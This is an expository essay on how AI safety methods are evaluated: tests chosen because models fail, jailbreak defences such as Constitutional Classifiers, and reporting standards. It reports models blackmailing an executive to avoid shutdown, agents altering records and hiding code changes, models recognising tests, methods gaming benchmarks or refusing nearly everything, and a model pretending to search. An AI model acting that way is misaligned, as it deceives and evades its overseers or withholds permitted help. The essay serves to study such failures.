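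The tests included an open-ended version of the 4,174 questions, in which the model had to write an answer instead of choosing a letter. Across this and five other tests of general misbehaviour, a model with 120 billion weights misbehaved 17% of the time on average, compared with 41% for a control that had the same system prompt but not the special documents or new token. The wording of the prompt therefore can't explain the improvement. The training did not reliably help models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and prompts that resembled the ones used in training brought back some of the bad behaviour.

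O'Brien and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents. Prompting did about as well at preventing general misbehaviour and better at preventing harmful advice. It also preserved more of the harmless habits the model was supposed to learn, such as answering in German.

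## Test cases chosen because models fail on them

The blackmail tests in these studies differ from ordinary chatbot use. Their designers built situations that give a model a reason to misbehave, because a test on routine office work would probably have recorded no blackmail. This is an example of selection on failure, in which researchers choose the inputs, situations or models for a test because they know or expect failures there.

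Some researchers filter prompts for ones that a model fails on, as Lin and colleagues did for much of TruthfulQA. The prompts may be realistic, but difficult ones are much more common in the test than in real use. Other researchers invent a scenario that provokes misconduct, so the situation is artificial. Others deliberately train a flaw into a model, such as a false belief or a hidden aim, and then test whether a method can find or remove it. In these models, called model organisms after the animals that biologists study in laboratories, the flaw is artificial.

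Choosing test cases because some models fail on them can distort comparisons with other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models refuse less often than Astra on this set. OpenAI describes this result as expected and not representative of real traffic. Part of Astra's lead may be regression to the mean, because nobody selected the prompts for defeating Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps show that Astra hasn't just learned particular attacks, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage to the older models.

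### Why researchers test where models fail

The argument for choosing test cases that models fail starts from the claim that safety research is mostly about rare and severe failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and found rates from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. A company with hundreds of millions of conversations would still see many such failures, and a single one could matter a great deal if it helped someone make a chemical weapon. The claim doesn't cover all safety work, because some problems, such as made-up facts, are common enough to study in ordinary conversations.

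The next premise is that researchers can't show that a method reduces failures if the test contains none. A test with very few failures is almost as uninformative. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, using the usual 5% significance threshold. The number of independent samples it needs, both with and without the method, is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

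For a fall from 50% to 25%, the part in square brackets is 0.4375 and the denominator is 0.0625, so n is about 55. The table gives the number of samples needed to detect a halving from other baselines.

| Failure rate without the method | Samples needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55 |
| 5% | 900 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 |
| 0.0086% | 550,000 |
| 0.00001% | 470 million |

The fourth rate is a real forecast from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which predicts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. The last rate is one failure in 10 million. When failures are rare, detecting an improvement depends on how many failures the team observes. If the failure rate is 0.1% without the method, 47,000 samples contain about 47 failures without it and 24 with it, and a smaller gap is hard to tell from chance.

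A test without failures can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model doesn't fail in 5,000 random conversations, its true failure rate is probably below 0.06%. But if the unmodified model doesn't fail either, the result isn't evidence that the method reduced failures.

The last premise is that a reduction in failures where they are common is evidence of a reduction where they are rare. The sample-size calculation shows why a team can't easily measure the effect in real use, but it doesn't support this premise. The team still has to assume that the effect it measured on the test cases will carry over.

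How much of a method's benefit on these tests carries over to ordinary use depends on whether the same causes produce both sets of failures. Suppose 30% of a model's real failures resemble those in the test, and a method prevents 95% of that kind and no others. Real failures then fall by 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%. The test could also understate the benefit, because prompts a model fails on may be unusually difficult. A method that fixes few of those failures might fix most of the easier ones in ordinary use.

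### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried to stop jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological and other weapons. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution, and had language models generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier to block dangerous inputs and another to check the model's answer as it appears and stop it if it becomes dangerous.

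The best-known result is that the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The 4.4% figure comes from Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), while the paper gives only "less than 5%". According to the summary, the test used 10,000 synthetic prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get past classifiers. All the attacks in the paper's test targeted ten questions about chemical weapons.

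The 86% baseline was measured on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its normal safety training, using prompts built to defeat such training, so it does not measure how often users obtain weapons information. The researchers removed prompts that failed to produce a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This makes sense because a garbled prompt that no model can answer does not test a defence. They did not select prompts by their success against the safety-trained model, so the 86% was a new measurement, and regression to the mean is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

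The team also compared the system with cheaper alternatives that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, given written instructions with or without examples. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks and refused fewer ordinary requests than any of these alternatives.

Another experiment in the paper gives some evidence about transfer. Before building the final system, the team paid people to attack a prototype, and later tested several configurations on a random tenth of the attackers' prompts.

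| Test | Without classifiers | With classifiers | Drop in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic jailbreaks, final system | 86% | 4.4% | 81.6 | 95% |
| Prompts from human attackers, prototype | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 | 96% |

The baselines differ by a factor of six, but the relative reductions are almost the same, as one would expect of a filter that catches a fixed fraction of attacks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests used different classifiers, topics and thresholds for success. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a system that refuses that much will block many attacks too.

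Sharma and colleagues used real traffic to measure only how much the final system increased refusals. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 random conversations, or 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. They could not have measured how well the classifiers block harmful requests this way. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a successful request for weapons information, a sample of 5,000 would have a 5% chance of including any.

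Neither average traffic nor a fixed list of attacks is enough to measure protection against a determined attacker, who chooses the prompts and can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Anthropic therefore ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, which is a better test of the defence. Some 339 participants who passed at least the first question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions for the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a jailbreak that worked on all the questions. The classifiers clearly made attacks much harder, but neither 4.4% nor 95% measures how well they held up against people who could adapt.

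Anthropic tested a later version in the same two ways. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. In a separate test, attackers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk weakness.

### Blackmail scenarios

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, a model acting as a company's email agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. A chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison gives the blackmail rates for five models, each sampled 100 times: 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

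Anthropic explained that it had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. The 96% blackmail rate is strong evidence that Claude Opus 4 could choose blackmail under these conditions, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model would do so in actual use. Details of the scenario also affect such rates. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a similar scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often if the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

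The researchers also measured behaviour outside the scenarios when they tried to fix the problem, so their results are a useful test of the last premise. Training Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the test scenarios reduced its misbehaviour in those scenarios about as much as training it on conversations giving ethical advice, but the near-copies did little to improve its results on the broader automated audit.

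As a control, the researchers repeated the advice experiment without the last step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude's values. The misbehaviour rate was then 19%, close to the original 22%. So the questions and the chat format contributed little, and nearly all of the gain depended on the quality of the answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on synthetic scenarios similar to the blackmail test. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call training this close to a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while removing little of it.

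The model may also have learned to recognise the test. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that one set of scenarios used to test Sonnet 4.5 was very similar to scenarios used in its training. On that set, the share of responses mentioning that the model was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during later training. A blackmail rate near zero could then mean either that the model wouldn't blackmail anyone or that it knew the scenario wasn't real.

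Invented scenarios are generally easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to identify those from tests. It labelled 99.99% of the scheming-test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. While working through the scheming tests, the model wrote in its reasoning 26.8% of the time that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of the time in real use.

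The automated audit also uses simulated situations, so it can't measure how often models misbehave in real use. It does show whether a method works beyond the scenario that inspired it, which the blackmail rate alone can't. A follow-up to the blackmail work, published by Anthropic, describes different problems in other simulated settings, where agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

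### Models trained to have a hidden aim

Researchers who develop methods for finding hidden aims in models need test models whose hidden aims they already know, so that they can score the methods against the right answer. They usually make such a model by fine-tuning an ordinary one on a narrow set of examples.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow finetuning can make the task too easy. They studied 33 narrowly finetuned models, including some with false beliefs and others trained on bad advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

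These differences revealed the topic of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they translated into words such as "culinary". When the team added the differences back into the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking a cake.

The team then gave this information to an AI agent based on GPT-5, let it send each model five prompts, and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent identified the broad topic or aim for 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. With the differences but no prompts, the agent succeeded for 82%.

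The likely explanation is that every training example was about the same subject, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject whatever the input. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference with those of the original model. This made predictions of the training text worse in all three models tested and predictions of ordinary text better in two. As a control, they used differences between activations at random positions in chat text, which had almost no effect. Like the bookshelf vector, this is a stricter control than random numbers.

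Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the traces. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad topic. However, the models also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, especially Llama 3.2 1B. This may be why some of the traces disappeared.

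The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or no detectable traces. An auditing method that succeeds on 91% of narrowly trained models could therefore fail on a model that developed a bad aim during ordinary training. The ranking of methods might also change, because reading activation differences would lose the advantage that narrow training gives it. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the narrow training data while checking that the model still learns the intended flaw.

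### Difficult cases from real conversations

Developers can avoid some of this artificiality by choosing difficult cases from real use. OpenAI does this in its Production Benchmarks, which it introduced because models were scoring too high on its older tests to show further progress. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that the company built the benchmarks around conversations in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

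GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy on 21% of the selected prompts but in only 63 of every 100,000 replies in real use, a rate about 330 times lower. This gap wouldn't matter for comparing models if changes in the failure rate on the selected prompts reliably predicted changes in real use.

Williams and colleagues checked this directly across three successive model releases. They compared the selected prompts with a method they call deployment simulation, in which they took a random sample of past conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the failures, and after release the team applied the same grader to real conversations.

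The table shows some of the cases in which the selected prompts were most misleading.

| Type of content and releases | Failures on selected prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% to 0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
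| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0% to 0% | 0.1 to 2.0 |

In the first two rows, the selected prompts greatly exaggerated a real improvement. In the next two, they showed a change in the wrong direction. For example, sexual content seemed to become less common when it had become more common.

The selected prompts predicted the direction of change correctly in 16 of 27 comparisons, and the simulation did so in 20. The gap was wider in the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the selected prompts right in 7 and the simulation in 12. Guessing would be right about half the time.

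This is the best available evidence against the last premise, but it's weaker than the score of 7 out of 13 makes it look. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where neither model failed on any selected prompt, so the test predicted no change. Those misses illustrate the second premise, since a test without failures can't detect an improvement or a decline. In the ten cases where the selected prompts predicted a direction, they were right seven times and the simulation nine times, a difference that could easily be chance.

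The study also compares whole model releases, which differ in many ways at once, and a single safety method might have a more uniform effect. Still, a team that reports a gain only on selected prompts is assuming that the gain holds more generally. That assumption was unreliable in this study, even though the selected prompts came from real conversations.

Deployment simulation also makes errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast this behavior in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though they did better where the rates changed substantially. The team found that the simulation's largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated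 and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, instead. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher failure rate 63.9% of the time. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates are rough, but a researcher testing a safety method could use them to check a result from selected prompts.

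### Weighting the results back to real frequencies

Dividing a score on difficult cases by how much more difficult they are than normal use gives a simple estimate for real use. OpenAI does this in a test for harmful stereotypes linked to a user's name in a model's answers. The test has more than 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini. OpenAI describes these prompts as about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by 10.

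Dividing a model's failure rate on selected prompts by a fixed number to estimate its rate in real use works only if the ratio between the two rates is the same for every model. In data from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5's failure rate for hateful content was about 1,000 times as high on the selected prompts as in real use. For GPT-5.2, the ratio was about 120, so a divisor calculated from GPT-5 would have underestimated GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of nearly nine.

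Stratified sampling is more reliable. The researchers divide real conversations into groups, test more heavily in the groups where they expect failures, and then weight each group by its share of real traffic:

real failure rate = sum over groups of (share of traffic × failure rate in the group)

Suppose a filter flags 1% of conversations as risky. The unmodified model fails in 5% of these and in 0.01% of the rest. A safety method halves the failures in the flagged group but has no effect elsewhere.

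| Group | Share of traffic | Failures without the method | Failures with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Not flagged | 99% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| All conversations | 100% | 0.060% | 0.035% |

The method reduces failures by 50% in the flagged group and by 42% across all real use. A team needs about 900 flagged conversations per condition to detect the 50% reduction. If it sampled equally from all conversations, it would need about 119,000 per condition to detect the 42% reduction.

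For the weighting to work, the team has to know each group's share of real traffic and draw conversations at random within each group. Every conversation also needs some chance of selection. A test built only from past failures doesn't meet this last condition because it excludes conversations that earlier models handled well, and weighting can't correct for a group with no samples. A collection of older models' failures would have been unlikely to reveal that GPT-5.1 had begun using its browser as a calculator. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have exposed this behaviour before release.

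The group that the filter doesn't flag still takes many conversations to test. In the example, this group contains only about a sixth of the failures that occur without the method, but the team wouldn't know that in advance. If the team tested 10,000 unflagged conversations and found no failures, the true failure rate in that group could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, the group would account for more than a third of all failures, and the method's overall benefit would be smaller.

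Even a very large random sample may contain no examples of the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the bias. They add that this would still miss failures caused by a new model's abilities if the old conversations give the model no opportunity to use them.

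## What papers should report to show that a gain transfers

Readers can reweight a result from difficult cases only if the paper explains how the team chose those cases. They also need to know how the team prompted the unmodified model and whether it tried simpler methods. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several sets of rules for this kind of evidence, each aimed at different failures.

### Four proposals and what each would catch

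In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, an early proposal, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) recommended that researchers test steered models on open-ended text, account for the probability the model assigns to each answer, measure different behaviours on a common scale, and compare the results with those of the unmodified model.

In one example, they steered a model towards accepting changes from its developers, then asked it to authorise a more formal tone. It chose "yes" when offered two options, but without them it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. In another example, they steered the model towards immediate rewards, but it still wrote that it would rather wait for a better car. The model had given the words "latter" and "immediate" the same probability, 39%, so another run could easily have gone the other way.

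These rules would show when a gain appears only on multiple-choice questions. Pres and colleagues' test follows the rule about open-ended text only loosely. They measured the probability the model assigned to answers written by GPT-4, and didn't score text the model wrote itself. Their rules wouldn't reveal that a written instruction works better than steering, because they compare steering only with the unmodified model.

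Sun turned the six controls from the truthfulness study into a checklist of seven requirements. Its minimum standards include judge models from more than one family, two judging prompts, 1,000 resamples and three random seeds. It also requires researchers to report what share of the test was in the training data and to give separate results for answers that aren't refusals.

The rules about judges would catch errors that more test questions can't fix. One trained add-on gained 1 point with Sun's main judge, lost 3 with the same judge under a different prompt, and lost 21 with a judge from another family. The rule about refusals would catch methods that only make a model more cautious. As Sun increased the strength of contrastive decoding, truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but informative ones fell from 76% to 42%.

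A team could meet all seven requirements and still use a bad prompt for its baseline. The checklist covers sampling settings but not prompts, although changing the prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by up to 19 points. It also doesn't require a sham control or a test in realistic use.

*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) calls for researchers who study deception, scheming and other human-like misbehaviour to state which of three kinds of evidence supports each claim. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular setting, as judged by a particular scorer. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has consistent effects that matter for safety in plausible real use. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires interventions and tests of rival explanations.

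A steering paper that reports a large gain on two-option questions has behavioural evidence. It would need a sham control to show that the computed direction caused the gain, and a realistic test to show that users are safer. The three kinds of evidence aren't successive steps, since a team can identify the cause of a narrow behaviour without showing that the behaviour harms anyone.

Gupta and colleagues show why controls are needed by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences. A judge then rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A team that finds a similar rate after training a model on harmful advice therefore can't attribute that rate to the advice being harmful. Gupta and colleagues also rescored one set of stored answers with different judges and thresholds, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Their proposal would catch exaggerated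 claims about causes and real-world use. It is less helpful for deciding whether a method is worth using, because it doesn't require a comparison with one that needs fewer resources.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want reviewing to continue after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed in ways that made the results incomparable. They propose a platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and small corrections, and turn the practices that hold up into guidelines. Software would record which claims depend on which evidence and warn readers when an assumption fails.

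Continuous review could catch almost any failure, including ones nobody thought to put on a checklist, but only if someone looks for it. Some of this review already happens informally. For example, a reader's objections narrowed the claims that Chandak and colleagues' essay on low baselines could support. Lan and colleagues note that such exchanges are scattered over forums and chat servers, where newcomers rarely find them. Their platform has no users yet.

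None of these proposals makes a written instruction a standard comparator, although in AxBench that comparison changed the picture of steering completely.

### A reporting table for an invented paper

The table below combines the proposals and adds the missing comparator. The invented paper's abstract reports that a steering vector cut sycophantic answers from 70% to 30% on 400 questions. An answer counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a user's false claim.

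| What to report | Failure it would catch | The invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Best-effort baseline, and how the team tuned it | Wrong prompt, template or settings | 45% with the best of five prompts, chosen on 100 other questions; 27% with the vector after the same tuning |
| Cheap comparator | A method nobody needs | 30% with the best of five written instructions |
| Sham control | Wrong explanation of the gain | 36% to 44% with 19 vectors made from unrelated sentences |
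| Scores in at least one realistic regime | A gain confined to the test | In 2,000 real conversations per condition: 6.0% unmodified, 5.6% with the vector, 3.8% with the instruction |
| Absolute gain and odds ratio, with 95% intervals | Chance, and misleading comparisons between baselines | 18 points (11 to 25); odds ratio 2.2 (1.6 to 3.0) |
| How the team selected test cases | Unrepresentative questions, regression to the mean | 400 of 3,000 questions, kept because an older model failed them |
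| Prompts, answers and scores for every test case | Scoring errors | Released; a second judge puts the gain at 16 points |

A properly prompted baseline reduces the vector's gain from 40 points to 18, and the odds ratio from 5.4 to 2.2, but someone who read only the abstract would conclude that the vector more than halves sycophancy. The vector does beat all 19 shams, which is good evidence that its direction matters. However, its 3-point lead over the written instruction has a 95% interval from −3 to 9 points, so the two could be equally good.

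In real conversations, the vector lowers sycophancy by only 0.4 points (interval −1.0 to 1.8), while the instruction lowers it by 2.2 points (0.9 to 3.5). The low baseline of 6% could explain part of the vector's small effect, but not all of it, because an odds ratio of 2.2 would still predict a drop of 3.2 points from that baseline.

A company should use the instruction. An interpretability researcher might still want to study the vector, because the comparison with the shams suggests that the team found something specific in the model.

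### A study that already reports much of this

Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers covers several rows of the table. They chose ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. For each, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small open model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the questions, and they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

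The team then tested whether the gains transferred. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In an automated audit, where another AI invented new situations to provoke the failure, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

The audit also shows where benchmark gains stopped being useful. On deception, the method that ranked first on the benchmark did no better in the audit than a mid-ranked one. A method near the bottom, with a small positive benchmark score, did worse than no training.

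For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The team implemented every idea and trained the model with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison was uneven because the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw a result. On three problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities. A second attempt might have fixed this. The costs were closer, at $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time and about $960, excluding GPUs, for five agents running for 48 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and don't treat this as a direct comparison. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) call the human ideas "one-shot"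 in the abstract of another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

The study doesn't compare the training with a written instruction, even though a suitable one was available for deception. The agents' deception benchmarks came from MASK, and one of the human proposals cites a finding that an instruction to be honest raised MASK scores by 8.8 to 12.2 points. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the training adds beyond what a sentence in the system prompt could achieve.

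There is also no sham-training control, such as 30 minutes of training on unrelated text. An extra experiment on sycophancy partly makes up for this. When the agents could use only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, their best methods closed 4.5% to 6.0% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 26.4% when they could use any technique. So not just any fine-tuning produces the full gain. But the restricted methods were still meant to reduce sycophancy, so they aren't true sham controls.

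The check for lost abilities was weak. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed, because a check with 200 test prompts can miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. A developer might reject a method that reduces deception by making the model noticeably worse at following instructions.

Chen and colleagues also didn't measure failures in real use or test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In their closest approach to a production setting, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents had been optimising their score on that audit, so this result lacks the independent test that makes the main findings convincing.

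### Benchmarks in exploratory research

Some interpretability researchers think strict measurement can come too early. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, point out that biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells. Interpretability researchers still disagree about basic concepts, such as whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. Olah and Jermyn think a precise measurement is of little use if nobody knows whether it tracks the property of interest. In their own work on sparse autoencoders, summary statistics made a new training technique look promising until they inspected the features.

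Olah and Jermyn don't reject numbers, and they warn that researchers can easily fool themselves with qualitative results. Their main test is whether an observation has too much structure to have come from chance or the instrument, as with the first drawings of cells seen under a microscope.

One of AxBench's creators replies that without benchmarks, ideas succeed because they are fashionable. Famous groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to justify every assumption. A shared benchmark lets a newcomer with a strange idea get a hearing by scoring well. He argues that fashion explains the popularity of sparse autoencoders, which dominated interpretability from mid-2024 to early 2025 without a record of experimental success. Most negative results carried little weight until influential supporters published negative results of their own. He shares the worry that benchmarks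 encourage people to refine old ideas, but notes that his team built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, so researchers can replace benchmarks as their questions change.

The history of sparse autoencoders supports this reply, but it doesn't show that every interpretability paper needs a benchmark. A researcher who describes an unexpected pattern in a model's activations has no gain to report. But if a researcher reports a 20-point drop in deception, they have already chosen a summary statistic, and Olah and Jermyn's warning about metrics is a reason to provide more evidence about what it measures. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that authors label exploratory work clearly and word their conclusions accordingly.

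### Private data, costly tuning and gaming

Most academics can't get the conversations needed for a realistic test. Public collections such as WildChat are a rough substitute. A company can publish failure rates from private conversations while releasing individual answers only for its public tests. Outsiders couldn't check the private figures, but they would at least know whether the company had tested for transfer.

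Papers can tune methods equally by using a fixed budget, such as five prompts for the baseline, five written instructions and five steering strengths. This is more practical than searching for the best possible version of every method. When the budgets have to differ, authors can report the number of attempts for each method, as Chen and colleagues do. Lan and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing is impractical for the largest models.

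Researchers can also game any fixed test, sometimes without meaning to. Chen and colleagues measured this by having agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, where it had never been scored, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

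In a repeat of the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks, each team of agents improved on its own test, but the average change on the other tests was close to zero. Some of the rejected methods had raised their scores by making the model refuse nearly everything. With one of them, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

A method needs at least one test that wasn't used to develop it, along with a check on harmless requests. A test kept out of development loses much of its value once researchers start using it to choose methods, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

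### Whether checklists change practice

Machine learning conferences have used reporting checklists for several years, with modest results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of reviewers who answered a question about the 2019 checklist at NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, found the authors' answers useful for evaluating a submission. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), which relied on authors' own answers, found signs that authors in language research reported more after conferences introduced a checklist, but the improvement then seemed to stall.

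The best evidence on whether checklists improve reporting comes from animal research. In 2015, the journal *PLOS ONE* randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to its usual process or to one that asked authors to complete a checklist based on the ARRIVE reporting guidelines. Trained reviewers then compared the manuscripts with 108 detailed criteria. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* reports that no manuscript in either group met them all. That is a demanding standard, but only one item on the checklist improved, with the share of manuscripts giving adequate details of animal husbandry rising from 52.1% to 74.1%.

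Journal endorsement of the ARRIVE guidelines doesn't seem to help much either. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* found no significant difference in fully reported items between journals that supported the guidelines and journals that didn't. There is some evidence that mandatory checklists work better. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* cites a comparison in which reporting at ten *Nature* journals improved relative to other journals after they made a checklist mandatory. But only three papers in its own sample included a checklist, and the answers sometimes didn't match the paper.

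These findings support asking for a short table rather than a long checklist, but a short table can also be wrong. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) notes that an author who fabricates results can still tick every box on a checklist. Well-known advice is also easy to ignore. Researchers have warned about biased judge models for years, yet *MetaSteer* (2026) describes reliance on a single judge as typical of steering research.

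Chen and colleagues checked what their agents did instead of relying on the agents' own reports. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the description. The evaluation software scored only methods that had passed these checks. Most conferences couldn't check every submission this closely, but they could require authors to release their prompts, answers and scores so other researchers can check them.

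In work on answer formats, Lyu had to generate new answers to measure the effect of boxing them, which left the size of the effect in published results unknown. If the original teams had released their models' answers, Lyu could have rescored those instead.
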